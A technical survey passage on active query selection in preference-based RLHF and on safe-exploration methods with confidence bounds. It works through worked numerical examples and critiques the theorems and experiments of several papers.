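The same formula limits how long a large width can survive if the learner always asks about the widest pair. Leave out the slopes and let V be the sum of zz⊤ over past questions plus λ times the identity. If feature differences have length at most 1, the determinant of V can grow by a factor of at most (1 + T/(λd))^d in T questions. Each question multiplies it by 1 + w², where w² = z⊤V⁻¹z for the pair asked. Because V only grows, no width measured this way ever increases, so the largest w that remains after T questions satisfies

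T·log(1 + w²) ≤ d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

With d = 10, λ = 1 and T = 1,000, w is at most 0.22. Spreading the questions evenly over ten perpendicular directions would give 0.10. This limit doesn't apply to questions chosen at random, because the pool may contain very few pairs in some direction.

### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Their algorithm, APO, searches over all prompts and all pairs of answers and asks about the prompt and pair with the largest √(z⊤H⁻¹z). An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues chose the prompt and one answer this way but drew the other answer at random. Das and colleagues object that the random answer usually loses, so the human's choice provides little information.

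They also construct a problem in which choosing prompts at random fails. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two answers each. The feature difference between the first and second answers is (1, 0) for 999 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the last one. The true weights are θ* = α·(1/2, √3/2) with α = 13.8, so the first answer leads by 6.9 on every prompt and wins 99.9 percent of comparisons. A learner that requests comparisons on 50 random prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing the unusual prompt and seeing the first answer win every time. The best fit of length at most α is then (α, 0), which scores the first answer 6.9 below the second on the unusual prompt. The learner therefore picks the second answer there, though its true reward is 6.9 lower.

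APO would ask about the unusual prompt in its first or second question. If the first answer wins both comparisons, which has a probability of 99.8 percent, the best fit is exactly θ*. The example favours APO because Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss from the random learner's mistake is only 0.007.

After T comparisons, APO averages all its past estimates and picks the answer with the highest average fitted reward for each prompt. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

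S^(3/2) · √(κd/T) · √(d·log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)),

apart from one more logarithmic factor. S is the largest allowed length of θ. The proof compares the best answer to a prompt with the one APO picks. APO's average estimate ranks its own pick at least as high, so the true loss is at most the average error of the past estimates on this pair. Each of those errors is at most the pair's width at the time, multiplied by the size of the ellipsoid. The pair's width was never larger than that of the pair APO asked about, and the determinant argument limits the widths of the pairs asked. The factor √κ appears when the proof replaces H by V/κ. Das and colleagues believe it is unavoidable for errors measured in reward.

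The theorem doesn't specify its constants. If they were all 1, then with ten features, S = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound would stay above 4, the largest possible loss, until about 500,000 comparisons had been made.

The experiments used far fewer. In the first, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to label the preferred text in each pair. From a pool of 5,000 labelled pairs, APO reached a higher test accuracy with 5 percent of the pairs than random selection did with 40 percent. They also compared a policy trained on APO's reward model, fitted to 10 percent of the pairs, with one trained on the best random-selection model, fitted to 40 percent. The APO policy won in 60 percent of cases. The classifier's labels contained no random mistakes, so this test lacked the noise that the theory assumes.

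The second experiment used gemma-2b and Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. With 2,000 comparisons each, APO's policy again won 60 percent of the time. To make selection matter, Das and colleagues had built a training pool in which the two rewards differed by less than 1 in 56 percent of pairs, compared with 43 percent in the source data.

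### Choosing a whole batch

People often judge pairs in batches, so the learner has to choose several questions before seeing any replies. The practical version of APO computes all widths at the start of a batch and picks the pairs with the largest widths. If the pool contains 50 near-copies of the pair with the largest width, all 50 may end up in the same batch.

Because V depends only on the questions, the learner can choose several questions before anyone replies. It picks the widest pair, adds it to V, recomputes the widths and picks the next pair. By the determinant formula, each pick is the question that increases det V the most. Statisticians call maximising this determinant D-optimal design. The step-by-step method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible gain in log det V.

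*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines this with randomised exploration, like PROSTO's, for tasks such as robot control, where a person compares two sequences of actions. The algorithm draws a weight vector from a Gaussian distribution with covariance proportional to V⁻¹, then trains a policy for the resulting reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. This avoids having to search for policies that produce the two sequences with the largest width, which is computationally intractable even for small problems.

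The mean of the Gaussian depends on the goal. Centring it on the current estimate keeps the policies good during learning, and the total regret after T rounds is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. Centring it on zero gives pure exploration, with no preference for behaviour that looks good, so the policies tried during learning can be poor, but the final one loses at most about √(κd³/T). This is √d times the rate of APO, and the extra factor is a known drawback of random draws.

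To ask fewer questions, a second version collects pairs of sequences without asking about them until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C. It then applies D-optimal design to the collected pairs and stops asking once the determinant is as large as it would have been after asking about every pair once, so it may skip many pairs. With a feature vector of ten entries and length at most 1, C = 1 and λ = 2, the algorithm does this at most about 90 times in 10,000 rounds. This doesn't help in every problem, since any method with regret of order √T needs a number of questions proportional to T in the worst case.

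The main experiment used only one task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, and computed preferences from the task's own reward. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal design reached the highest performance and needed clearly fewer questions than the other two. The paper shows this reduction only as curves.

### When only the order matters

A wide interval is harmless if the learner just needs to know which answer is better and the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, build their methods on this observation. Their goal is to predict the better answer correctly for every pair in a fixed pool. If D(z) is the error limit for a pair and ⟨θ̂, z⟩ its fitted lead, their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest

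D(z) − |⟨θ̂, z⟩|.

This quantity is how much further the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. The learner can stop when the quantity is negative for every pair.

They compare this greedy rule with APO's on a pool of d pairs, each of which tests a different weight. One pair has a true lead of ε and the others have a lead of 1. APO keeps all widths about equal, so it asks about every pair as often as the near-tie requires, and the total number of questions grows like d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about a pair once its order is clear, so its total grows like d + 1/ε². The table gives the numbers for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first two rows use the sufficient stopping condition from Zhao and Jun's proof.

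| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Always the widest pair (APO) | 708,000 |
| Greedy rule | 64,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | 1,900 |

About 90 percent of the greedy rule's comparisons concern the near-tie, where choosing the wrong answer would lower the reward by only 0.1. If the lead were exactly zero, the rule would never stop. A learner that can accept small mistakes should also drop a pair when the pair's whole interval lies within the tolerance around zero.

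The lower bound in the last row comes from a general theorem. To be right with probability 1 − δ, a method must collect enough evidence against every model that reverses the order of at least one pair. Specifically, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and each such model must reach log(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.1 for δ = 0.05. The best division of questions among the pairs reaches this level for all these models with the fewest comparisons.

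A second algorithm by Zhao and Jun comes with an upper bound. It works in rounds, halves its target precision each time and removes pairs whose order has become clear. Apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of a warm-up phase, the number of comparisons is at most of order

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of z⊤H(λ)⁻¹z/⟨θ*, z⟩².

Here λ gives the share of questions each pair receives, and H(λ) is the average of σ′·zz⊤ weighted by these shares, using the true slopes σ′. The value of ρ* is large if some pair has a small lead and is hard to test. The bound therefore depends on the pool's difficulty, whereas APO's bound is the same for easy and hard pools.

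Zhao and Jun prove that the lower bound is at least log(1/(2.4δ))·8ρ*/κ, so ρ* is close to the best possible when rewards are moderate. The gap can be wide when leads are large. If the pool has a single pair with a lead of 10, ρ* is 220, but the lower bound is only 3 comparisons. ρ* is large here because σ is flat at large leads, even though a few replies would be enough to show which answer wins.

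The algorithm's interval requires that the questions don't depend on the replies, so the algorithm ends by asking all the questions from the main rounds again and fitting the final model to the fresh replies. This roughly doubles the number of replies needed for those rounds. The 2011 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allows adaptive questions, as do the confidence sequences of the earlier sections, although Zhao and Jun cite that bound as one of many with the same restriction as theirs. The greedy rule never repeats its questions, so its stopping rule has no guarantee with this interval, but it would have one with an error limit that holds at all times.

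The warm-up also requires many comparisons. For ten perpendicular feature differences, slopes of 0.227 and δ = 0.05, its formula gives about 1.7 million. The learner must know the smallest true slope to compute this number.

For the experiments, Zhao and Jun fitted a linear reward to fixed features from the language model Gemma 2 and selected pairs in batches of 50. They compared the greedy rule with five baselines:

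- random selection
- the pair with the smallest fitted lead
- a threshold rule for pairs that arrive one at a time
- APO
- D-optimal design

On the Anthropic dialogues, the greedy rule had the highest average test accuracy over 50 random splits of the data. D-optimal design did well early and then slowed down, while choosing the smallest fitted lead started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to D-optimal design ignoring the replies, but their formula for it contains the fitted slopes, which depend on the replies. The data set has only one fixed reply per pair, so asking again can't average out the noise, although the theory assumes it can.

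They also used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule did better than every baseline at all three labelling budgets. Its gains were smallest over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### The best option, a good policy or the whole reward

The comparisons a learner needs most can depend on its goal. Suppose three answers A, B and C have rewards 10, 5 and 4.9. Finding the best one takes a few comparisons, because A beats each of the others 99.3 percent of the time. Ranking all three correctly with 95 percent probability takes at least about 1,700 comparisons, nearly all of them between B and C. Estimating the reward differences with a standard error of 0.5 takes only 16 comparisons of B and C, but about 600 of A and B.

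To find the best option, it is enough to compare answers that might still be best. The pair-selection rule of Ben Yahmed and colleagues concentrates on these pairs by adding the fitted rewards to the width. Learning a good policy requires finding a good answer to each prompt, but not the exact rewards of bad answers. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should also rank the second-best answer above the third, which neither goal requires.

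Identifying the whole reward is the most demanding goal. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies it for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps. A person compares two sequences of actions, and the learner tries to find a reward function that predicts the preference between any two sequences. Such a function remains useful if the environment changes and a new policy has to visit states that the old policy avoided.

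They first assume that the person always prefers the sequence with the higher total reward. The learner must then sort all SA combinations of state and action at each step. If it fixes its questions in advance, it has to compare every pair of combinations, which takes H·SA(SA − 1)/2 questions in the worst case. If it can use earlier replies to choose the next question, it can apply a sorting algorithm, and the lower bound falls to order H·SA·log₂(SA). With 50 combinations and 10 steps, the first formula gives 12,250 questions and the second about 2,800. Leaving out even one necessary question can make the error as large as the whole range of rewards, because either of the two sequences in that question could have the higher reward and the true difference may be arbitrarily large.

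With Bradley–Terry replies, the learner can also measure the size of the differences. If the person reported exact win probabilities, SA − 1 comparisons per step would be enough, or 490 in the example. Because each reply is a single bit, the learner must repeat each comparison, and the total number needed depends on which comparisons it chooses. The best choice is a chain in which each combination is compared with the one that has the next higher reward. Drago and colleagues measure the quality of a chain by V, the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its comparisons, where p is the win probability. V is close to its maximum of 1/4 when all comparisons are close to ties.

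The order of the rewards is unknown at first, so the learner can't start with this chain. The algorithm of Drago and colleagues queries all pairs in turn, keeps upper and lower limits on p(1 − p) for each one and drops pairs that can't belong to a nearly optimal chain. It then estimates the rewards from the chain that remains. To reach an error of ε, the whole procedure needs on the order of S⁴A⁴H·log(1/δ)/(ε²V²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With 50 combinations, S⁴A⁴ alone is 6.25 million. The factor 1/V² is probably also too pessimistic. A comparison's information about the reward difference is proportional to V, so halving V should double the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it.

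Zhao and Jun ask about near-ties because their order is still unclear, and stop when it becomes clear. Drago and colleagues also favour near-ties, but for a different reason. They want to learn the whole reward, and σ is steepest at near-ties, so each reply there reveals the most about the size of the difference. They see this as a possible weakness of the Bradley–Terry model, since one might expect a clear preference to be more informative than a hesitant one. They also assume that the learner can show the person any sequence without first producing it in the environment.

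### When following the current estimate is enough

All these methods use widths or random draws to explore. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a common objective makes this unnecessary. Developers often want a chatbot to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before RLHF. They maximise

J(π) = average reward − (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀),

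where a larger η means a weaker penalty. In each round, the greedy algorithm draws one answer from the policy that is optimal for the current best fit and another from π₀. The person compares them, and the algorithm refits the model. For a finite class of N reward functions that contains the true one, with rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

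e^η · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is an eluder dimension for reward differences. If d_E grows at most logarithmically, as it does for linear rewards, the regret grows more slowly than any power of T. Without a penalty, the best possible rate is √T.

One benefit of the penalty is that the algorithm keeps trying every answer that the reference policy might give, even if the current fit underrates it. The optimal policy for a reward function r gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀·e^(ηr), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the reference policy. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times π₀.

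Second, small reward errors cause very little loss. The loss in J is exactly KL(π̂‖π*)/η, where π̂ is the learned policy and π* the optimal one. For small errors, this is about η/2 times the variance of the reward error over the policy's answers. Suppose η = 1, the reference policy gives two equally good answers equally often, and the fitted difference between their rewards is off by 0.1. The loss is then about 0.00125. Without a penalty, an error of 0.1 can make the policy switch entirely to an answer that is up to 0.1 worse. With the penalty, the regret grows only logarithmically because the sum of squared errors does.

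The theorem's guarantee weakens as η grows, because the factor e^η is 2.7 for η = 1 but 22,000 for η = 10. When η is small, learning can gain little. By Hoeffding's lemma, a chatbot that always follows the reference policy π₀ loses at most η/8 per round, or 0.125 for η = 1. The theorem also doesn't help find excellent answers that π₀ almost never gives. If π₀ gives an answer once in a million times, the optimal policy for η = 1 gives it less than three times in a million, so finding it barely improves the objective.

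The simulations used linear rewards, six possible answers and η = 1. The greedy algorithm's regret grew at about the same rate as that of two versions with an exploration bonus, but was slightly higher. This fits the theory, which gives the greedy algorithm a worse constant.

### Keeping an explicit confidence set

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, studies linear rewards without a penalty and uses a log-loss confidence set for both exploration and caution. In each round, the algorithm first looks for an exploring policy whose average answer differs from that of the previous policy in the direction that past questions have covered least. The person compares one answer from each of these two policies. The algorithm then chooses the new policy π that maximises

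min over r in the set of [average reward of π under r − average reward of the previous policy under r].

Keeping the previous policy would give a value of zero, so the best value is never negative. If the true reward function is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the total regret after K rounds is of order κd√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and the limit on the length of θ. Jia also proves a lower bound of order d√K, so the two bounds differ by a factor of κ. The regret counts only the chosen policies, not the worse answers that the exploring policy may show people.

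This result doesn't contradict the one for greedy sampling, because the objectives differ. Without a penalty, the best policy may rely on answers that the reference policy almost never gives, so a learner has to explore to find them. Its regret then grows like √K instead of log T and includes a factor of κ.

In practice, Jia replaces the confidence set with a term that penalises reward functions with high log-loss. The program has no radius or failure probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Jia tested it with 300 rounds of 32 comparisons, judged by GPT-4, on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Starting from LLaMA2-7B, the better of two versions averaged 57.6 percent correct, against 50.8 for the best competing method and 48.4 before preference training. With Qwen2-7B, the figures were 72.4, 67.6 and 63.6.

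Removing the exploring policy lowered the final scores. Fitting the reward model first and then optimising the policy for that single fit lowered them much more. This suggests that caution about the reward contributed more to the gains than the choice of questions did, but the benchmarks measure correct answers rather than the reward in the theorem.

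## How is the bound used to keep learning safe?

The previous section's rules for choosing questions favour options that the models in the confidence set score differently. This is harmless if a question only takes up a person's time. But a robot usually has to carry out a manoeuvre before anyone can judge it, and a chatbot in use has to send an answer before anyone can rate it, so the least understood options may be the most dangerous to ask about.

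### Acting on the lower limit

Safe learning methods take an action only if the lower confidence limit on its safety meets the required threshold. Let h = g − b be an action's safety margin, where g is its harmlessness score and b is the threshold, so that a person calls the action safe with probability σ(h). If the confidence set contains the true model, the true margin is at least the smallest margin under any model in the set. The learner may therefore take an action if this smallest margin is not negative. It checks this before every action, whereas a pessimistic learner with a fixed data set uses the same reasoning but chooses only once.

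The earlier figures for a single pair also apply to a single option. With the likelihood-ratio interval, the rule allows an option after 60 replies if 70 percent of people call it safe, and after about 280 if 60 percent do.

If people can judge an option only after the learner has used it, the learner has to learn about options that are not yet allowed from similar ones that are. Suppose x measures how far a setting is from a known safe one, and the margin is h(x) = 1 + wx, where the slope w is unknown but lies between −2 and 2. Before any replies, the learner must allow for w = −2, so it may go only up to x = 0.5. If replies from this range narrow w to between −1 and 0, the limit moves to x = 1.

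The example also shows why the learner needs a safe starting point with a positive margin. If the margin at x = 0 were 0 instead of 1, the learner could never leave x = 0, where replies contain no information about w. If no setting were known to be safe, the rule would forbid every setting and the learner would collect no data.

The lower limits also have to hold at all times simultaneously, because a single wrong limit can lead to an unsafe action, and correcting it later doesn't undo the harm. With a confidence sequence, the probability that the learner ever takes an unsafe action is at most δ, however long it runs. Computing a new 95 percent interval at each step doesn't guarantee this. The rule is also more likely to pass an option when the replies happen to overstate its safety.

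### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Some problems require only the final choice to be safe. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a manufacturer who wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95 percent of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories but has to ask customers whether they like the taste. The learner may violate the constraint while it learns, because a bad cookie does no harm in a trial and a bad driving controller does no harm in a simulator.

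Their algorithm, ACOL (Adaptive Constraint Learning), assumes a known reward and an unknown constraint, both linear in the option's features. Each query returns a noisy measurement of the constraint value rather than a single bit. ACOL tests only options whose confidence interval includes the limit and whose reward is higher than that of the best option known to be acceptable. For example, if fewer calories are better and a 110-calorie cookie is known to be acceptable, ACOL doesn't test 120-calorie cookies. When there are no options left to test, ACOL returns the best acceptable one. The number of queries grows with one over the squared distance between an option's constraint value and the limit, just as it grew with one over the squared lead in Zhao and Jun's ranking problem.

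ACOL plans each round's queries in advance because this allows a narrower confidence interval. Lindner and colleagues point out that the 2011 interval of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which allows adaptive queries, is wider than one for queries fixed in advance by a factor of about √d for d features. In simulated tests, ACOL did about as well as an oracle that chose its queries using the true constraint.

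They also found that a learned constraint carries over to new situations better than a penalty in the reward. In one driving scenario, three vehicles block the road. A controller that is only penalized for getting too close tries to drive through them to keep its speed, while a controller with a constraint stops.

### Yes/no safety labels

Keeping every action safe during learning is simplest when the people giving feedback never make mistakes. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) studies a learner that can ask, between episodes, whether an action in a given state is safe. Its algorithm, SABRE, keeps all candidate safety functions that agree with the labels so far. It takes an action only if all of them classify it as safe, or if a policy known to be safe would take it. For a cleaning robot, that policy might be to stand still.

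After an episode, SABRE requests feedback on every action in the states it visited that some remaining candidates classify as safe and others as unsafe. This includes actions it never took, so a robot that has stopped near a staircase can learn that rolling forward is unsafe without falling down. To find states with such actions, SABRE uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise a reward for reaching them, choosing only among policies already known to be safe. A learner that pursued only its actual task might rarely visit the states needed to determine what is safe.

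SABRE is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action. The failure probability δ applies only to whether the final policy is within ε of the best safe one. For episodes of H steps, the number of labels grows like H²·log(1/ε), while the number of episodes grows at least like H⁴/ε. Halving ε therefore at least doubles the number of episodes but adds only a fixed number of labels. In a small simulated task, SABRE reached a nearly optimal return within 7,000 episodes. It requested labels for roughly 0.2 percent of the state–action pairs it met and took no unsafe action in five runs.

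This certainty depends on perfect labels and on a class that contains the true safety function. If labels are assumed to be perfect, a candidate gives probability zero to any label it contradicts, so one such label makes its log-loss infinite and eliminates it at any radius. If people make mistakes, one wrong label permanently eliminates the true safety function.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, allow noisy labels. They also reject the assumption that a safe action always exists. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall, no action will save it, so the learner has to avoid such states in advance. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, fits a generalized linear model to the labels, which for yes/no replies is the logistic regression used throughout. The lower limit on the margin of an action with features φ is

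⟨φ, ŵ⟩ − β·√(φ⊤W⁻¹φ),

where ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and W is the sum of φφ⊤ over past actions. Early in learning this limit is very loose, so LoBiSaRL also computes a second one from the known safety of the starting state and a limit on how fast safety can change. It uses the higher of the two. It then subtracts the most safety that it could lose by the end of the episode if it switched to a conservative policy at the next step, such as driving slowly at constant speed. It takes the action only if the result is at least a threshold z.

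The confidence bound behind this guarantee holds at each step with a stated probability, but the paper includes no union bound to cover all the steps together. The paper also states the bound for all state–action pairs at once, but the multiplier β doesn't depend on the number of features. A bound with such a multiplier is valid only for a pair chosen in advance, like the large-sample interval in the running example.

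Wachi and colleagues also treat safety as random, so an action with margin z is safe with probability σ(z). For all 50 actions in an episode to be safe with probability 95 percent, each has to be safe with probability 99.9 percent, which requires a margin of about 6.9. (Their theorem raises 1 − σ(z), rather than σ(z), to the power of the number of steps, apparently by mistake.) With the likelihood-ratio interval and δ = 0.05, proving a margin this large for a single option takes about 12,100 yes replies in a row.

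LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions in tests on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. A version that checks only the current step took 3.3 on average, and a learner that ignores safety took 26.8. LoBiSaRL earned 76 percent of the reward of the learner that ignores safety, while the version that checks only the current step earned 86 percent.

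### Safe exploration with human votes

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* brings this stricter kind of safety to RLHF. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG (Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient), changes the d parameters θ of a policy in small steps. Every policy it uses along the way, including the slightly altered ones it tries out to find a good direction, must have average harmlessness above a threshold for each of m constraints, such as limits on toxicity or privacy violations. Because the constraints apply to averages, a policy can satisfy them and still occasionally give a harmful answer.

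Chen and colleagues use three kinds of one-bit questions:

- Which of two answers is more helpful?
- Which of two answers is less harmful, for each constraint?
- Does a single answer meet the required level of harmlessness, for each constraint?

The first two show how small changes to the policy affect helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is needed to measure how far the policy is from violating a constraint, because comparisons can't locate a threshold.

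Several people answer each question, and the algorithm estimates the margin by applying the inverse of σ to the share who say yes. A unanimous vote would give an infinite margin. Earlier methods avoided this by capping the share of yes votes. Chen and colleagues instead extend the inverse of σ in a straight line beyond the largest possible margin. In their simulation, margins are at most 6.67, and a unanimous yes counts as 7.67.

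The estimated margin is biased because the inverse of σ is curved, even though the share of yes votes is unbiased. An answer with a margin of 2.2 gets a yes with probability 0.9. With 8 voters, all say yes 43 percent of the time, and the estimated margin averages 4.2. With 64 voters, the average is too high by less than 0.1. The straight extension makes the curve smooth enough to prove that the bias is at most L₂/(8M) for M voters, where L₂ is the largest second derivative of the inverse of σ. With capping, the available argument gives only a bound of order 1/√M.

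**The confidence width.** The algorithm averages the estimated margins of N answers from the current policy. The average differs from the policy's true margin by at most

w = e + L₂/(8M) + (G + κ)·√(2ι/N), where ι = log(2(2m + 1)/δ) + 1/4.

Here e is the error from cutting off long interactions, G is the largest possible total score, and κ is the curvature constant for reward differences up to G. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In place of the true margin, the algorithm uses a lower limit, the estimated margin minus w.

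The number 2m + 1 in ι comes from a union bound. In every iteration, the algorithm estimates one direction of improvement for helpfulness, m directions for harmlessness and m margins, and it allows each estimate a failure probability of δ/(2m + 1). A second union bound over T iterations gives a total failure probability of at most Tδ. With three constraints, 2,000 iterations and a total failure probability of 0.05, each of the 14,000 estimates can have a failure probability of about 3.6 in a million. This makes the last term of the width about one and a half times as large as for a single iteration.

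Every iteration collects new replies about a policy that is already fixed. The standard Hoeffding inequality therefore applies, conditional on everything that happened before, and the proof doesn't need a martingale. The drawback is that the algorithm discards all replies from earlier iterations, and the developer has to choose T in advance.

To estimate which direction improves the policy, the algorithm draws random directions v and, for each one, tries a policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number. People compare this policy's answer with the current policy's answer to the same prompt. The algorithm inverts their votes to estimate the difference in score, then averages (d/μ)·v·(estimated difference) to approximate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Both policies use the same random numbers to produce their answers, which reduces the noise because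 the answers are often identical and the difference is then exactly zero.

The algorithm then increases helpfulness plus η·Σ log(margin), where the sum is over the constraints and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. The gradient weights each constraint's harmlessness by η/margin. With η = 0.05, this weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05, so the closer the policy gets to a boundary, the more strongly the step points away from it. Using the lower limit instead of the estimated margin increases this weight further.

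**A step that can't cross the boundary.** Let a be the lower limit on a margin, s an upper limit on how fast the margin changes along the step, and K a limit on the curvature of the margin as a function of θ. A step of length u then lowers the margin by at most su + Ku²/2. The algorithm never takes a step longer than

u = a/(√(Ka) + 2s).

Substituting this length shows that the step lowers the margin by at most a/2. For example, with a = 0.2, s = 0.3 and K = 0.5, the longest allowed step is 0.22, and it lowers the margin by at most 0.08. If several constraints apply, the step can be no longer than the shortest of their limits.

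Repeated halving could still bring a margin close to zero. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, near a boundary, some direction always improves all the nearly violated constraints at once. Once the smallest margin is low enough, the logarithmic terms dominate and the product of the small margins can't fall further, so every margin stays above cη. Because μ is small, the trial policies' margins stay above cη/2. Even under the most favourable conditions, c is 0.08 for one constraint and only 0.00001 for three.

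### The number of replies

ZO-LBPG needs about ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ replies, ignoring logarithms and constants, to come within about ε of the best safe policy. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256. This term is so large because the margins appear in denominators. Near the boundary, a small error in a margin causes a much larger error in the direction of the step, so the algorithm must estimate the margins to within about ε² instead of ε. Each of the ε⁻² iterations therefore needs ε⁻⁴ answers, with ε⁻² voters for each answer.

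Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, does not depend on the number of parameters, d. But it is larger than the second term, which grows as d⁵, only if ε is below 1/d⁵, or about 0.00003 with 8 parameters. The second term therefore dominates at any realistic accuracy, which explains why they trained so few parameters.

### The experiments

ZO-LBPG was compared with a primal-dual method that Qiang Liu, Kline and Wei had published earlier in 2026. That method penalizes constraint violations, raising the penalty while the policy is unsafe and lowering it while the policy is safe. Its theoretical guarantee is only that the policy is safe on average over the run.

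The first test was a simulated task with 6 states, 18 parameters and three constraints, run ten times for 2,000 iterations. The second used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, which was kept frozen while only 8 added parameters were trained. This test was run three times for 300 iterations. Both tests used only simulated judges. For the language model, existing reward and cost models supplied the scores, and 256 judges per question voted according to the Bradley–Terry model.

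| Test | Method | Unsafe policies | Worst margin | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 64 voters | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 below optimum |
| Simulation, 64 voters | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below optimum |
| Simulation, 8 voters | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 below optimum |
| Simulation, 8 voters | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below optimum |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
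| Language model | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |

In the simulation, the initial policy was 1.44 below the optimum. ZO-LBPG closed 60 percent of that gap with 64 voters and 35 percent with 8. The language model started with a helpfulness of 2.39. Part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from unsafe policies, but its safe policies still averaged a helpfulness of 2.86. Training for helpfulness alone raised the score to 3.52 but made the model clearly unsafe.

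The primal-dual method was not designed to stay safe at every step, so its violations are not surprising. The comparison would have been more informative if the method had used a stricter threshold as a buffer, since its worst margin in the simulation was only slightly negative. The paper doesn't report such a test.

The safety result for the language model is also less certain than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues estimated each policy's margin with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true margin behind the lowest estimate, 0.025, could be slightly negative. They checked only the average margin of the trial policies in each iteration. In the simulation, they could check every policy, and the lowest margin among the trial policies was 0.048.

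Neither test used the proven widths. In the simulation with 64 voters, the formula for w gives about 1,270, while the initial margins were between 0.26 and 0.52, so the algorithm couldn't have certified even its starting policy. Nearly all of this width comes from the bias term, because L₂ is about 619,000 when reward differences can reach 6.67. The language model experiment used 1,024 answers per iteration, while the paper's formula gives more than 10¹⁷, even with the most favourable constants.

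Chen and colleagues instead set the widths to about 2.5 standard errors in the simulation and 2.9 for the language model. These widths omit the bias from inverting the votes, which can be large with 8 voters. They set the curvature limit K to five times the largest measured value. This makes K 0.5 in the simulation, while their formula gives at least 88. They also used δ = 0.05 in each of the 2,000 iterations, so the theorem's limit on the total failure probability is 100, which guarantees nothing. Cautious steps with hand-set widths kept the policies safe in these tests, but the tests don't check the guarantee itself.

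Even so, each run with the language model needed 524,288 votes per iteration, or about 157 million in total, to adjust 8 parameters. A simulation run with 64 voters needed 1.3 billion.

### Learning without a reward model

ZO-LBPG fits no reward model, so its guarantee doesn't require the true reward function to belong to a chosen class and needs no covering number or radius for one. The policy also can't exploit errors in a fitted reward model. The guarantee still assumes that people vote independently and that their votes follow a known σ.

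However, ZO-LBPG learns nothing it can reuse. A reward model applies feedback on earlier answers to new ones, and a confidence sequence combines all feedback since the start. ZO-LBPG estimates only the margins of its current policy and how they change nearby, so it needs new feedback after every step. It can't determine whether a particular answer is safe, because its error bound covers only averages over a policy's answers. It also can't determine whether a policy far from the current one would be safe.

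### Testing a finished model

A developer who needs only the final model to be safe can train it by any method and test it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach called HC-RLHF. The method fits a reward model to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model to comparisons of harmfulness. It then trains a chatbot for high reward and low average cost, with an extra buffer on the cost so that the chatbot is likely to pass the test.

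In the test, the chatbot answers prompts held back from training, and the cost model scores the answers. If the upper confidence limit on the average cost is at most zero, the method returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to an earlier model. The limit comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the average score is normally distributed. With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, the limit is only 0.02 standard deviations above the average. The margin can be this small because the chatbot is fixed before the test and the developer computes the limit only once.

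The guarantee applies to scores from the learned cost model, not to human judgements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method doesn't return a chatbot whose average score under the cost model is too high. δ accounts only for the random choice of test prompts and answers. If the cost model underestimates some kind of harm, adding test prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average score but doesn't correct the model's error. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

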